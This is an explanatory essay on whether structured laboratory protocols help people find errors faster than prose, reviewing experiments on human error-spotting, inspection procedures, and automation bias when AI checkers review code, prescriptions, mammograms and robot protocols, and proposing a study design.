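Nobody seems to have tested whether people find errors faster in structured laboratory protocols than in prose ones. Searches of the web, arXiv and PubMed in October 2026 found no experiment in which people reviewed the same protocol in both forms, though a company may have run a private trial. The published evidence all comes from related tasks, such as students checking AI-written answers to maths problems and programmers looking for mistakes in code. It suggests that a clearer format helps people find errors in short texts, and that telling reviewers how to search may help just as much.

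Biologists have reviewed protocols in recent studies, but not to test whether format affects how fast they find errors. The scientist who checked BioPlanner's pseudocode compared it with the original protocols. Li and colleagues paid five biologists with doctorates $5 a case to audit 400 protocols with planted errors. The biologists were given the type and location of each error and only had to judge whether these labels were right, so they weren't searching for unknown errors.

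### What "faster" should mean

Speed alone is a poor measure of how well people find errors. A reviewer who spots "incubate for 5" in the flawed Bradford protocol after 30 seconds and stops reading has found defects at a rate of 120 an hour, but has missed five of the six. Another reviewer could find all six by flagging every line. "Faster" should therefore mean more defects found per hour at a stated false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that the reviewer flags. Researchers should also report recall, the share of defects found, so that stopping early doesn't count as being faster.

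The invented figures below show why false alarms matter. Two reviewers each spend 10 minutes on the Bradford protocol, one reading it as prose and the other in a structured format.

| | Prose | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 3 | 4 |
| False alarms | 1 | 10 |
| Defects found per hour of reading | 18 | 24 |
| Defects found per hour, if each false alarm takes 2 minutes to clear up | 15 | 8 |

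The structured version looks faster until somebody has to deal with the false alarms.

It also matters what the structure consists of, because a new format can change several things at once:

- **Layout** is how the text looks on the page, such as one step per line or a diagram instead of a paragraph.
- **Explicit fields** are named slots for particular facts, such as a buffer's composition, which show up as blank if nobody fills them in.
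- **A reading procedure** tells the reviewer what to look for and how, for example to trace every material back to the step that made it.

A laboratory can have any of these without the others. For example, it could give reviewers a procedure for reading prose protocols without converting those protocols to a structured format.

### Students checking AI-written solutions

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this question. In it, 125 undergraduates at two American universities checked solutions to school maths problems, which a language model had written in four to seven steps. Each student saw ten solutions, all in one format, of which nine contained a planted error and one was correct. They had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

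One group read plain text. Another read text that appeared one step at a time beside a summary of the problem, with matching quantities in the same colour. The other two groups had the same aids, but one read the solution as pseudocode and the other as a graph of linked boxes. The last column below combines the published accuracy and times, assuming that correct and incorrect solutions took equally long to check.

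| Format | Right or wrong judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution | Errors located per hour (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 | 33 |
| Text with colours and steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 | 43 |
| Pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 | 43 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 | 48 |

Most of the improvement in locating errors came from layout. Adding colours, a summary and separate steps, while keeping the solution in ordinary sentences, raised the share of errors located by 13 percentage points. Turning the sentences into pseudocode added less than one more point. The graph did best, but the differences between the three enhanced formats were not statistically significant.

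About 70% of the gain in errors found per hour came from accuracy and the rest from speed. The students were 5 to 7 seconds quicker with the enhanced formats, but no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper also reports the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake, so the evidence on time deserves extra caution.

The experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Each student saw only one correct solution, so each format's false-alarm rate would be based on only about 31 judgements. Real reviewers, by contrast, would hope that most of the protocols they read are sound.

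Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, did measure false alarms, and their results point the other way. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. These are the results for four of them:

| Format | False alarms on correct solutions | Wrong step identified | Preferred overall |
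|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

The differences in false alarms rest on few judgements. Each participant judged one problem in each format, so there were at most 50 judgements per format, divided between correct and altered solutions. The percentages are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 judgements for plain steps and 5 in 24 for the series of smaller problems. A difference of three false alarms could easily be chance. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so anyone who had already read a correct solution could recognise an error in the next version without working through it. The random order of the formats spreads this advantage across them, but the task is still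 unlike reading a protocol for the first time.

The two experiments may not conflict. Zhou and colleagues generated every format from the same tagged record, so only the presentation changed. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, and the more structured formats gave people extra material to read, such as a plan or a template. Their plain format was also already divided into steps. It may be that dividing a text into steps helps and adding extra material does not. For protocols, this favours a short table of steps over Autoprotocol, which takes 312 lines to express three sentences of the Bradford assay.

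Reviewers' preferences don't establish which format helps them find errors faster. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to locate, the most common answer was the series of smaller problems, which had the highest false-alarm rate of the six formats.

Neither experiment closely resembles protocol review. The maths problems were short and contained everything needed to check the answer. A similar layout might well help a biologist notice that 10 mL of dye isn't enough for 48 wells, since both numbers are in the protocol. It would help less with spotting the wrong wavelength, because the biologist would have to know the Bradford assay or look it up.

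### Programmers comparing code with its documentation

The best evidence on speed is more than 40 years old. Boehm-Davis (1983), in *Representation of Information in Software Documentation*, summarises six experiments for the US Navy, most of them with professional programmers. The researchers separately varied the notation (ordinary English, a constrained language with a few fixed keywords, or diagram symbols) and the layout (a plain sequence, a branching arrangement or a hierarchy). Sheppard, Kruesi and Curtis (1981) examined the same two factors in *The Effects of Symbology and Spatial Arrangement*.

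In the third experiment, 36 professionals compared program code with its documentation to find and correct three planted errors. They took an average of 18.7 minutes when the documentation was in English, 14.5 with constrained language and 14.2 with symbols. If they found all three errors, that is about 10, 12 and 13 errors an hour. Layout made little difference in this task. The summary gives no false-alarm rate.

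The errors were in the code and the documentation was correct, so the task was similar to checking a robot script against an approved protocol. The result suggests that a structured protocol would speed up that check. It is weaker evidence that structure helps people find errors in the protocol itself, because the programmers never had to question the documentation.

Boehm-Davis thought at least part of the advantage probably came from variable names. The English version described each variable in words, while the other two used the names in the code, so readers of the English version had to translate. Two later experiments fit this explanation. In one, the researchers put the code's names into an abbreviated English version, and notation had a weaker effect, although the task had also changed from finding errors to modifying programs. In the other, programmers wrote code fastest when the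 documentation used a constrained language modelled on their programming language.

If this is right, a reviewer benefits most from a format that resembles whatever they are comparing it with. Someone checking an Opentrons script would benefit most from a structured protocol that uses the same well names and units as the script. For someone checking the Bradford assay against Bio-Rad's English-language manual, pseudocode could mean more translation. Using the same names for materials in every document helps in either case and takes little effort.

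The first experiment in the series gives some idea of which defects a notation can help with. Seventy-two programmers answered questions using only the documentation. They were faster with constrained language or symbols than with English when they had to find a statement and work out which conditions led to it, a task rather like tracing "diluted lysate" back to the step that should have made it. Neither notation nor layout made a significant difference when they were given input data and asked for the value of a variable later in the program, which is closer to working out how much dye is left after 48 wells.

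Diagrams don't always help. In *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements*, Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames (1997) set out to replicate an experiment whose results had favoured text over graphical notation for describing decisions. In the Navy experiments, the branching layout helped programmers much more when they were modifying a program than when they were looking for errors, where it made little difference. The layout mainly clarifies which path to follow at a decision, so it would probably help more with a protocol that has "if" and "repeat" steps than with a Bradford assay that runs straight from start to finish.

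### Giving reviewers a procedure

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, tested the way people read while keeping the document the same. Eighteen professional developers at Lucent Technologies, in teams of three, inspected specifications for a car's cruise control and for a system that monitors water levels. The specifications contained 26 and 42 known faults, all of which had occurred naturally. The teams used one of three methods:

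- **Unguided reading:** each reviewer had a list of fault types and looked for all of them in any way they liked.
- **Checklist:** each reviewer also had a list of questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
- **Scenarios:** each reviewer looked for one class of fault by following a specific procedure. One reviewer looked for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions.

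An earlier version of the experiment had used 48 graduate students. The averages below come from the published results for each team.

| Method | Faults found by professional teams | Faults found by student teams |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 26% | 37% |
| Checklist | 16% | 33% |
| Scenarios | 38% | 51% |

Everyone had up to two hours to read, so the scenario teams were faster as well as more thorough, unless they also raised many more false alarms. Reviewers could record false alarms on their forms, but the results don't include a rate. The finding is promising but needs more support, because the professionals did only four inspections with each method, the same researchers led both versions of the experiment, and some replications by other groups reportedly found no advantage for scenarios.

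The checklist result should concern laboratories because a checklist is the obvious thing to give a reviewer. Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and come without instructions for answering them. An equivalent question in a protocol checklist might be "Are the quantities consistent?" With a scenario, the reviewer would instead be instructed to multiply the volume per well by the number of wells and compare the result with the amount prepared.

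A structured format doesn't make errors obvious by itself. Apart from an overview in English, these specifications used a formal notation based on tables, yet professionals reading without a procedure missed about three-quarters of the faults, and the scenario teams missed more than half.

After their members had read separately, the professional teams each met to combine their findings. On average, the teams found another 5.0% of the known faults in these meetings but failed to record 6.7% that a member had already found. A laboratory that reviews protocols in group meetings would do well to collect everyone's written comments first and keep all of them.

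*Structured peer review* describes a pilot in which 23 Elsevier journals tried something similar by giving peer reviewers a set of specific questions. According to PeerJ's *Article Spotlight*, reviewers agreed on their final recommendation in 41% of cases, compared with 31% in 2019–2021, and their reports covered more topics. But the pilot was not a randomised trial, and two reviewers can agree because they both missed the same mistake. Reviewers agreed least on the interpretation of data and the statistics, where expert judgement may matter most.

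### What explicit fields change

Explicit fields have a large effect on what people write down. In *The influence of structured reporting*, a comparison of head and neck ultrasound reports, structured reports scored 72.4% for completeness and 77.3% for accuracy, while free-text reports scored 20.5% and 12.5%. A reviewer would prefer the fuller reports, but the comparison measured how well people wrote reports, not whether readers could find mistakes in them.

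Another radiology experiment, *Structured reporting of prostate magnetic resonance imaging*, did test readers, who used written reports to plot findings on a diagram of the prostate. They made major mistakes in 109 of 200 cases with unstructured reports and 21 of 200 with structured ones. This is good evidence that structure helps readers take in information accurately. A technician following a protocol has a similar task, but a reviewer has to judge whether the information itself is correct.

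The main argument for using structured fields in review is that they make omissions easier to notice. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Structured Reporting Web Tool*, which concerns scans of swollen arteries, points out that someone reading free text can't tell whether a missing value was never measured. A blank field at least prompts the reader to ask. The same paper warns that structured reporting may make people less curious about unexpected findings. Similarly, a protocol reviewer who sees every field filled in might stop looking for problems that no field covers.

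There is some direct evidence from laboratory methods that filling in fields exposes gaps. For *Universal Workflow Language and Software Enables Geometric Learning* (2024), researchers transcribed protocol excerpts from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Advanced Materials* into a structured language. On average, the published versions mentioned 86% of the necessary chemicals and consumables but only 25% of the necessary equipment, although peer reviewers had accepted all of the papers. However, the researchers decided what counted as necessary, the sample was very small, and some of the missing equipment may have been too ordinary to need mentioning.

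Someone found the gaps by trying to fill in every field. The fields help a reviewer of the finished version find gaps only if the blanks are still there, so the fields are probably most useful to the author.

### Which defects each change could help with

The table applies these findings to the six defects in the Bradford protocol. It is mostly inference, because no experiment has tested these defects in these formats.

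| Defect | Layout | Explicit fields | Reading procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incubate for 5" | A little, if all the durations line up | Yes, if the unit has its own field | Yes: check the unit of every number |
| 10 mL of dye where the plate needs 12 mL | Yes, if the two volumes are close together | A little, since both fields look complete | Yes: multiply and compare |
| "Diluted lysate" that nobody made | Yes, especially in a graph | Yes, if each material has a source field | Yes: trace every material to its source |
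| 450 nm instead of 595 nm | No | No | Yes: look up every instrument setting |
| No zero-protein standard | No | Only if there is a field for controls | Yes: list the controls the assay needs |
| Lysis buffer with detergent | No | Yes, if composition has a field | Yes: ask what each buffer contains |

A reading procedure could help with all six, including the wrong wavelength, which the other two changes don't address. But it takes time, and someone has to write it. Porter and Votta estimated that their scenarios covered only about half the faults that the checklist did. A procedure also depends on the reviewer following it, while a blank field appears on the page even if no one is looking for it.

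Looking up all of a protocol's instrument settings in the manual is tedious when the protocol is written in prose, because the reviewer first has to find them. If the protocol is structured, software can list the settings for the reviewer to look up.

### Whether skill in the notation reverses the result

A format that helps a programmer may slow down a biologist who has never written code. None of these experiments tested biologists, but several suggest that familiarity with the format matters.

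In Porter and Votta's experiment, students found more faults than professionals with every method. The students were taking a graduate course in formal methods, while the professionals had two 75-minute lectures covering the notation, the inspection method and the forms. Most of each specification was in a formal notation, so the students' training may explain part of the difference. The professionals also arranged their own working times, so the conditions weren't quite the same.

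Formal logic is a more extreme case. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested how well people read a logic that describes how systems should behave over time. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. They made errors in all three tasks. A reviewer who misreads the notation can approve a defect even when the protocol states it clearly.

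In a study by Zhou and colleagues, students located errors more often in pseudocode than in plain text, though some may have found the syntax harder to follow. The pseudocode used colours and came with a problem summary, and each line did one small calculation. None of it was as hard to read as a loop that fills wells `3*i : 3*i + 3`.

It therefore seems plausible that people find errors faster in prose than in robot scripts, but less likely that they find them faster in prose than in a table with labelled columns. For biologists who don't code, the table is the safer choice until someone has tested both structured formats.

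### An experiment that would answer the question

The experiment needs at least three groups of reviewers. One would read prose, one would read structured text, and one would read the same structured text with the results of automatic checks. The structured text should be a plain table of steps, so that the experiment doesn't also become a test of programming skill. It could work like this:

1. **Prepare the protocols.** The researchers write 12 short protocols for common assays, each in a correct version and a version with one planted defect. Two protocols cover each of the six kinds of defect.
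2. **Produce every format from the same record.** If the prose says "incubate for 5", the table has 5 under "duration" and a blank under "unit". An accidental correction during conversion would ruin the comparison.
3. **Recruit biologists with and without coding experience.** The researchers assign people to the groups at random, separately for coders and non-coders, and give each person a short introduction to the format.
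4. **Have each person review 12 protocols.** Six are defective, one for each kind of defect, and six are correct. Everyone can consult the suppliers' manuals, as they could at work.
5. **Record the decision, the location of any defect, the proposed correction and the time.** A rating of confidence would also help. *STL* (2023), an experiment in which 62 adults judged plans for robots from formal rules, used a five-point scale for this.
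6. **Compare the groups** on defects found per hour, recall and the share of correct protocols flagged.

Each reviewer should stay with one format, because someone who has seen a blank field for a buffer's composition may start looking for the composition in prose too. Porter and Votta had the same concern, so they never let a team go back to unguided reading or a checklist after using scenarios.

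A fourth group that read prose with a written procedure would be valuable. If it did as well as the group with structured text, a laboratory could skip converting its protocols.

#### How many judgements it would take

Suppose reviewers find 50% of the defects in prose, and the researchers want to be able to detect an improvement to 65%. The usual standards are a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. The number of judgements needed in each group is:

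```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 - 0.50)^2
  = 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225
  = about 167
```

A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 170 judgements, where one judgement is one person looking for one planted defect. By comparison, Lim and colleagues had roughly 25 judgements of altered solutions for most formats, and Zhou and colleagues had about 280.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but six judgements by the same person are not, because a careful reviewer will tend to find most of the defects and a hurried one will miss most of them. If each person judges m defects, the researchers have to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results.

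| Correlation (ρ) | Judgements per group, at 6 defects each | Reviewers per group, at 6 defects each | Reviewers per group, at 12 defects each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 29 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 255 | 43 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 425 | 71 | 61 |

If reviewers differ a lot in ability, doubling everyone's workload only slightly reduces the number of reviewers needed. Recruiting more reviewers is better than giving each one a longer session. The protocols also need variety, because one unusually obvious defect among only 12 planted ones could distort the result. Drawing each person's 12 protocols from a larger pool would reduce this problem.

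Three groups allow two main comparisons: prose with structured text, and structured text with and without automatic checks. If the researchers halve the 5% threshold for each comparison to account for testing two, the 170 rises to about 205. With a correlation of 0.1 and six defects per reviewer, that means 52 reviewers per group, or 156 in total.

Finding out whether coding experience changes the result could take many more reviewers. If structured text helped coders by 15 points more than non-coders, detecting this would take roughly four times as many reviewers as detecting a 15-point improvement overall. If the format instead made coders 15 points better and everyone else 15 points worse, the gap would be 30 points, and the original number of reviewers would be enough. For individual kinds of defect, with 52 judgements of each kind per group, the experiment could reliably detect only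 very large differences, such as 50% against 76%.

The fees needn't be high. The 156 reviewers would read 1,872 protocols between them, which would cost $9,360 at the $5 per case that Li and colleagues paid. The total would probably be higher, because searching for an unknown defect takes longer than checking a labelled one. Recruiting 156 biologists for two hours each may be harder than paying them.

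## How automatic checks affect what reviewers notice

Automatic checks are supposed to leave the reviewer more time for the science. In the flawed Bradford protocol, software would find the three mechanical defects, and the reviewer could concentrate on the wavelength, the standards and the lysis buffer. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for whole laboratories. Instruments would report evidence that software can check, while people would interpret the results and make the most important decisions.

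Automatic checks help only if reviewers use the time they save to look for other defects. Reviewers may instead take a passed check as a sign that the protocol is sound, and read it less carefully. If the software raises too many false alarms, they may start to ignore its warnings, including the correct ones. Experiments on prescribing, programming and cancer screening give fairly good evidence that people trust software too much, but much less evidence on how they come to ignore warnings.

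### Errors that the software misses

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients, with and without automatic warnings. Each patient's list included one drug that was unsafe for that patient.

| What the software did | Cases in which students missed the unsafe drug |
|---|---|
| Warned about the unsafe drug | 8.3% |
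| No checking, as the students knew | 49.1% |
| Missed the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one | 77.8% |

When the software missed an error, students found it in only 22% of cases, compared with 51% when they had no software. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system.

The false warning makes this result harder to interpret, because some students may have stopped looking once they had an apparent error to deal with. But a protocol checker could easily cause the same problem, for example by wrongly reporting that nobody had zeroed the plate reader while failing to flag the 450 nm wavelength.

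Code reviewers seem to behave in a similar way. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave 29 developers programs with planted problems, such as logic errors and misleading documentation. In some cases, the developers started from a ChatGPT review that covered an average of 42% of the planted problems. In those cases they reported a median of 50% in their final reviews, the same as when they worked without help.

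If the developers kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings, they found only about one in seven of the problems it missed (8 of 58 percentage points). This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find. However, the aided developers also commented on fewer distinct lines of code, 371 compared with 484, and mostly stayed near the places ChatGPT had pointed out.

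The aided reviews weren't faster either, averaging 56 minutes compared with 42 for unaided reviews, although the difference was not statistically significant. In a third condition, the researchers gave developers a review that listed every planted problem and told them that software had written it. These developers took 57 minutes on average, probably because they still had to read and confirm every comment.

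Newer models would find more of the problems, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites this experiment as a reason for caution about AI-written reviews. Many developers are more optimistic. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from what developers say, and proposes that AI assistance makes reviewers more effective, but full automation makes reviews shallower and gradually weakens reviewers' skills.

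In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do after automatic checks pass. They had 36 people use an AI agent to write six short Python functions each. Two of the six functions had a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, although the instructions had explained that the tests covered only basic functionality.

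Participants went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these they only made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One function, for example, calculated a bill but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might never reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

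Participants fixed hidden defects more often just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this is weak evidence that failures briefly make people more careful. The experiment also had no group without automatic tests, so it can't show whether passing tests made participants less careful.

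In cancer screening, software can mark suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) or display a message beside it. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers when the software failed than when they had no software. In the paper's own experiments, 152 non-experts searched mammograms for cancers. Those who saw a message on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software found nothing, missed more cancers than those who saw a message only when the software suspected cancer. These experiments had no group without software, but the result is a good reason not to put a green tick beside every step of a protocol.

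Experience reduces the effect of wrong automatic suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

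### More defects found, but more of the worst ones missed

An automatic check can improve the overall result and still make reviewers worse at finding the defects it doesn't cover. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's protocols contain 100 defects, and the check catches 60 of them. A reviewer working alone finds half of all defects, but with the check in place finds only 35% of those the check missed.

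| | Found among the 60 the check catches | Found among the other 40 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Reviewer with the check | 60 | 14 | 74 |

With the check, the laboratory finds 24 more defects in total. The check stops 30 mechanical defects that the reviewer would have missed, but 26 scientific defects, which the check cannot detect, now get through instead of 20. The check therefore does more harm than good only if a scientific defect is more than five times as harmful as a mechanical one. That could be true where a robot would stop at a mechanical defect anyway, but a scientific one would waste a month of work.

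A weak automatic check can be worse than none, because reviewers may catch fewer defects when a check is in place. If a reviewer's detection rate falls from 50% to 35%, the check has to catch at least 23% of all defects to keep the total caught at 50% (0.23 + 0.35 × 0.77 ≈ 0.50).

The example assumes that the reviewer acts on every correct warning and that the checker raises no false alarms, so a real checker would do somewhat worse. The drop in vigilance could also be bigger, as in the prescribing experiment, where detection fell from 51% to 22%.

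### When warnings are often wrong

People can act on a false alarm. Lyell and colleagues found that students left out a safe drug in 64.3% of cases when software wrongly warned about it, compared with 7.4% without the software. The equivalent error in a protocol would be changing a correct temperature or volume because the software flagged it.

The students saw only three false alarms each, in a single session, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of them. People who work with warnings every day do complain about them. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, prescribers described excessive alerts as distracting. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers at the telecoms company said that an AI review tool saved them time. Three said that unsatisfactory reviews focused on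 irrelevant areas, and two said that they were factually wrong. These opinions don't show how many correct warnings people ignored.

There is some evidence that experts adjust to a system's record. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* found that radiologists considered the software's false-alarm rate when it reported cancer, but not when it reported none. People are sensible to be more sceptical of a system that is often wrong, but this also makes them more likely to reject a correct warning. If half of a checker's warnings are false, as could happen with AEGIS in a laboratory with few defective scripts, a busy reviewer can easily justify skipping them.

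People reject correct warnings even after looking at them. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, doctors read chest X-rays first without detection software and then with it. They accepted the software's finding for 67% of the abnormalities they had missed the first time. They accepted it less often for subtle abnormalities (55%) than for distinct ones (74%). This is another reason for a warning to include its evidence, as LabCompiler's repair records do.

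Showing warnings only on request reduces false alarms, but people also miss more real problems. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared software that marked mammograms automatically with software that people could choose to use. People with the optional version reported cancer on 17% of cancer-free images, compared with 30% for the automatic version, but they missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26%.

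### What BioMARS 2.0 checks before human review

BioMARS 2.0, the robotic laboratory described earlier, gives a structured report on each protocol it writes. In the original *BioMARS* (2025), AI agents filtered and refined the protocols. Version 2.0 adds a component called Critic, which applies fixed rules.

Critic compares the finished protocol with the plan that BioMARS generated from a published article. It checks for missing, repeated, unknown or reordered steps, and for inconsistencies in numbers, timing, alternative branches and citations. Its report lists the issues, the warnings and the status of the checks.

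Comparing the finished text with the plan should catch many mistakes that a language model might introduce while writing, but it would not reveal an error in the plan. BioMARS reduces this risk at an earlier stage by storing the source sentences for each step and using a program to confirm that quotations appear in the article. But a genuine quotation can still be wrong or irrelevant. If a published Bradford protocol wrongly gave 450 nm as the wavelength, the article, the plan and the finished text would all match, and the protocol would pass.

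Errors can also appear after the text is finished, when BioMARS converts it into robot actions. In one example, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash specified the wrong culture medium. Default settings are another risk, because the function for removing liquid removes all of it unless the instructions give an amount. One of the published protocols calls for replacing half the medium every two days, so if the conversion lost the word "half", the robot would remove all of it. This could happen even if a check of the text found no errors.

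Qiu and colleagues did not measure how many defects the people who approve these protocols found, or whether Critic's report helped them. Experts confirmed the quality scores for 376 protocols, but the system had helped to prepare the assessments they reviewed, so the draft scores may have influenced them, much as ChatGPT's comments influenced the developers. The published confidence intervals cover variation between tasks but not uncertainty in the experts' judgements.

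### What a review screen should show

A review screen should direct attention to what the software could not check. Here is an invented example for the Bradford protocol, after the author has fixed the dilution and the amount of dye:

```text
CHANGED SINCE THE VALIDATED VERSION
  Wavelength: was 595 nm, now 450 nm
  Standards: 0 ug/mL removed, 625 ug/mL added

OPEN QUESTIONS
  What does the lysis buffer contain?

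FILLED IN BY SOFTWARE
  Incubation: 5 minutes    Source text: "Incubate for 5"
  Flashes per well: 25     Source text: none (default)

NOT CHECKED
  Whether the wavelength suits the dye
  Whether the controls are sufficient
  Whether the buffer interferes with the dye

CHECKED
  Units, volumes, order of steps, equipment limits
```

The full protocol would follow, with the author's original sentence beside each step.

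The list of changes is probably the most useful part, because it shows both the wrong wavelength and the missing zero standard, neither of which structural checks would catch. It works only if the laboratory has a validated version to compare with. It could also draw reviewers' attention away from anything not on the list. If somebody reused an unchanged protocol with samples in a new, detergent-based buffer, the list would be empty but the results would still be wrong.

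The "not checked" list has to be specific, because the students and the programmers had both heard in general terms that the software was fallible and still missed many errors. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing what passing checks establish and highlighting untested requirements, but they did not try this.

| Feature of the screen | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Warnings without "passed" messages | Tested: fewer missed cancers, with non-experts |
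| General notice that checks are fallible | Used in two experiments, but not compared with having no notice |
| Specific list of what was not checked | Suggested, but not tested in these experiments |
| Values supplied by default | Not tested in these experiments |
| Unresolved ambiguities | Not tested in these experiments |
| Source sentence beside each step | Not tested in these experiments |
| Changes from a validated protocol | Not tested in these experiments |

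*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, tested labels similar to ones that would mark values filled in by software. Some reviewers saw a piece of code labelled as AI-generated, while others saw the same piece unlabelled. The label led reviewers to spend longer on the code but not to examine it differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists kinds of evidence that researchers still need to evaluate in code review, including records of where code came from and logs of its automatic tests.

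The timing of the warnings also matters. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automatic review only after the person has finished their own, but they did not test this order. Patterson and Kunar report that in laboratory studies of mammography, people detected cancers better when they first looked without the software than when they saw its marks from the start. In the chest X-ray study, where doctors also read the images alone first, at least one reader found 12 of the 13 abnormalities that the software missed.

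If reviewers have to look for every defect themselves before seeing any results, the automatic checks save them no time. A reasonable compromise is to return clear structural errors, such as a dye shortage, to the author before review. The reviewer would then read the corrected protocol with a list of the questions the checks did not cover, and write their own comments. They would see a language model's criticism of the science only after that, because it is more likely to contain false alarms and to steer their attention.

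Reviewers may want to see automatic feedback before they start their own review. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to get an AI review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.
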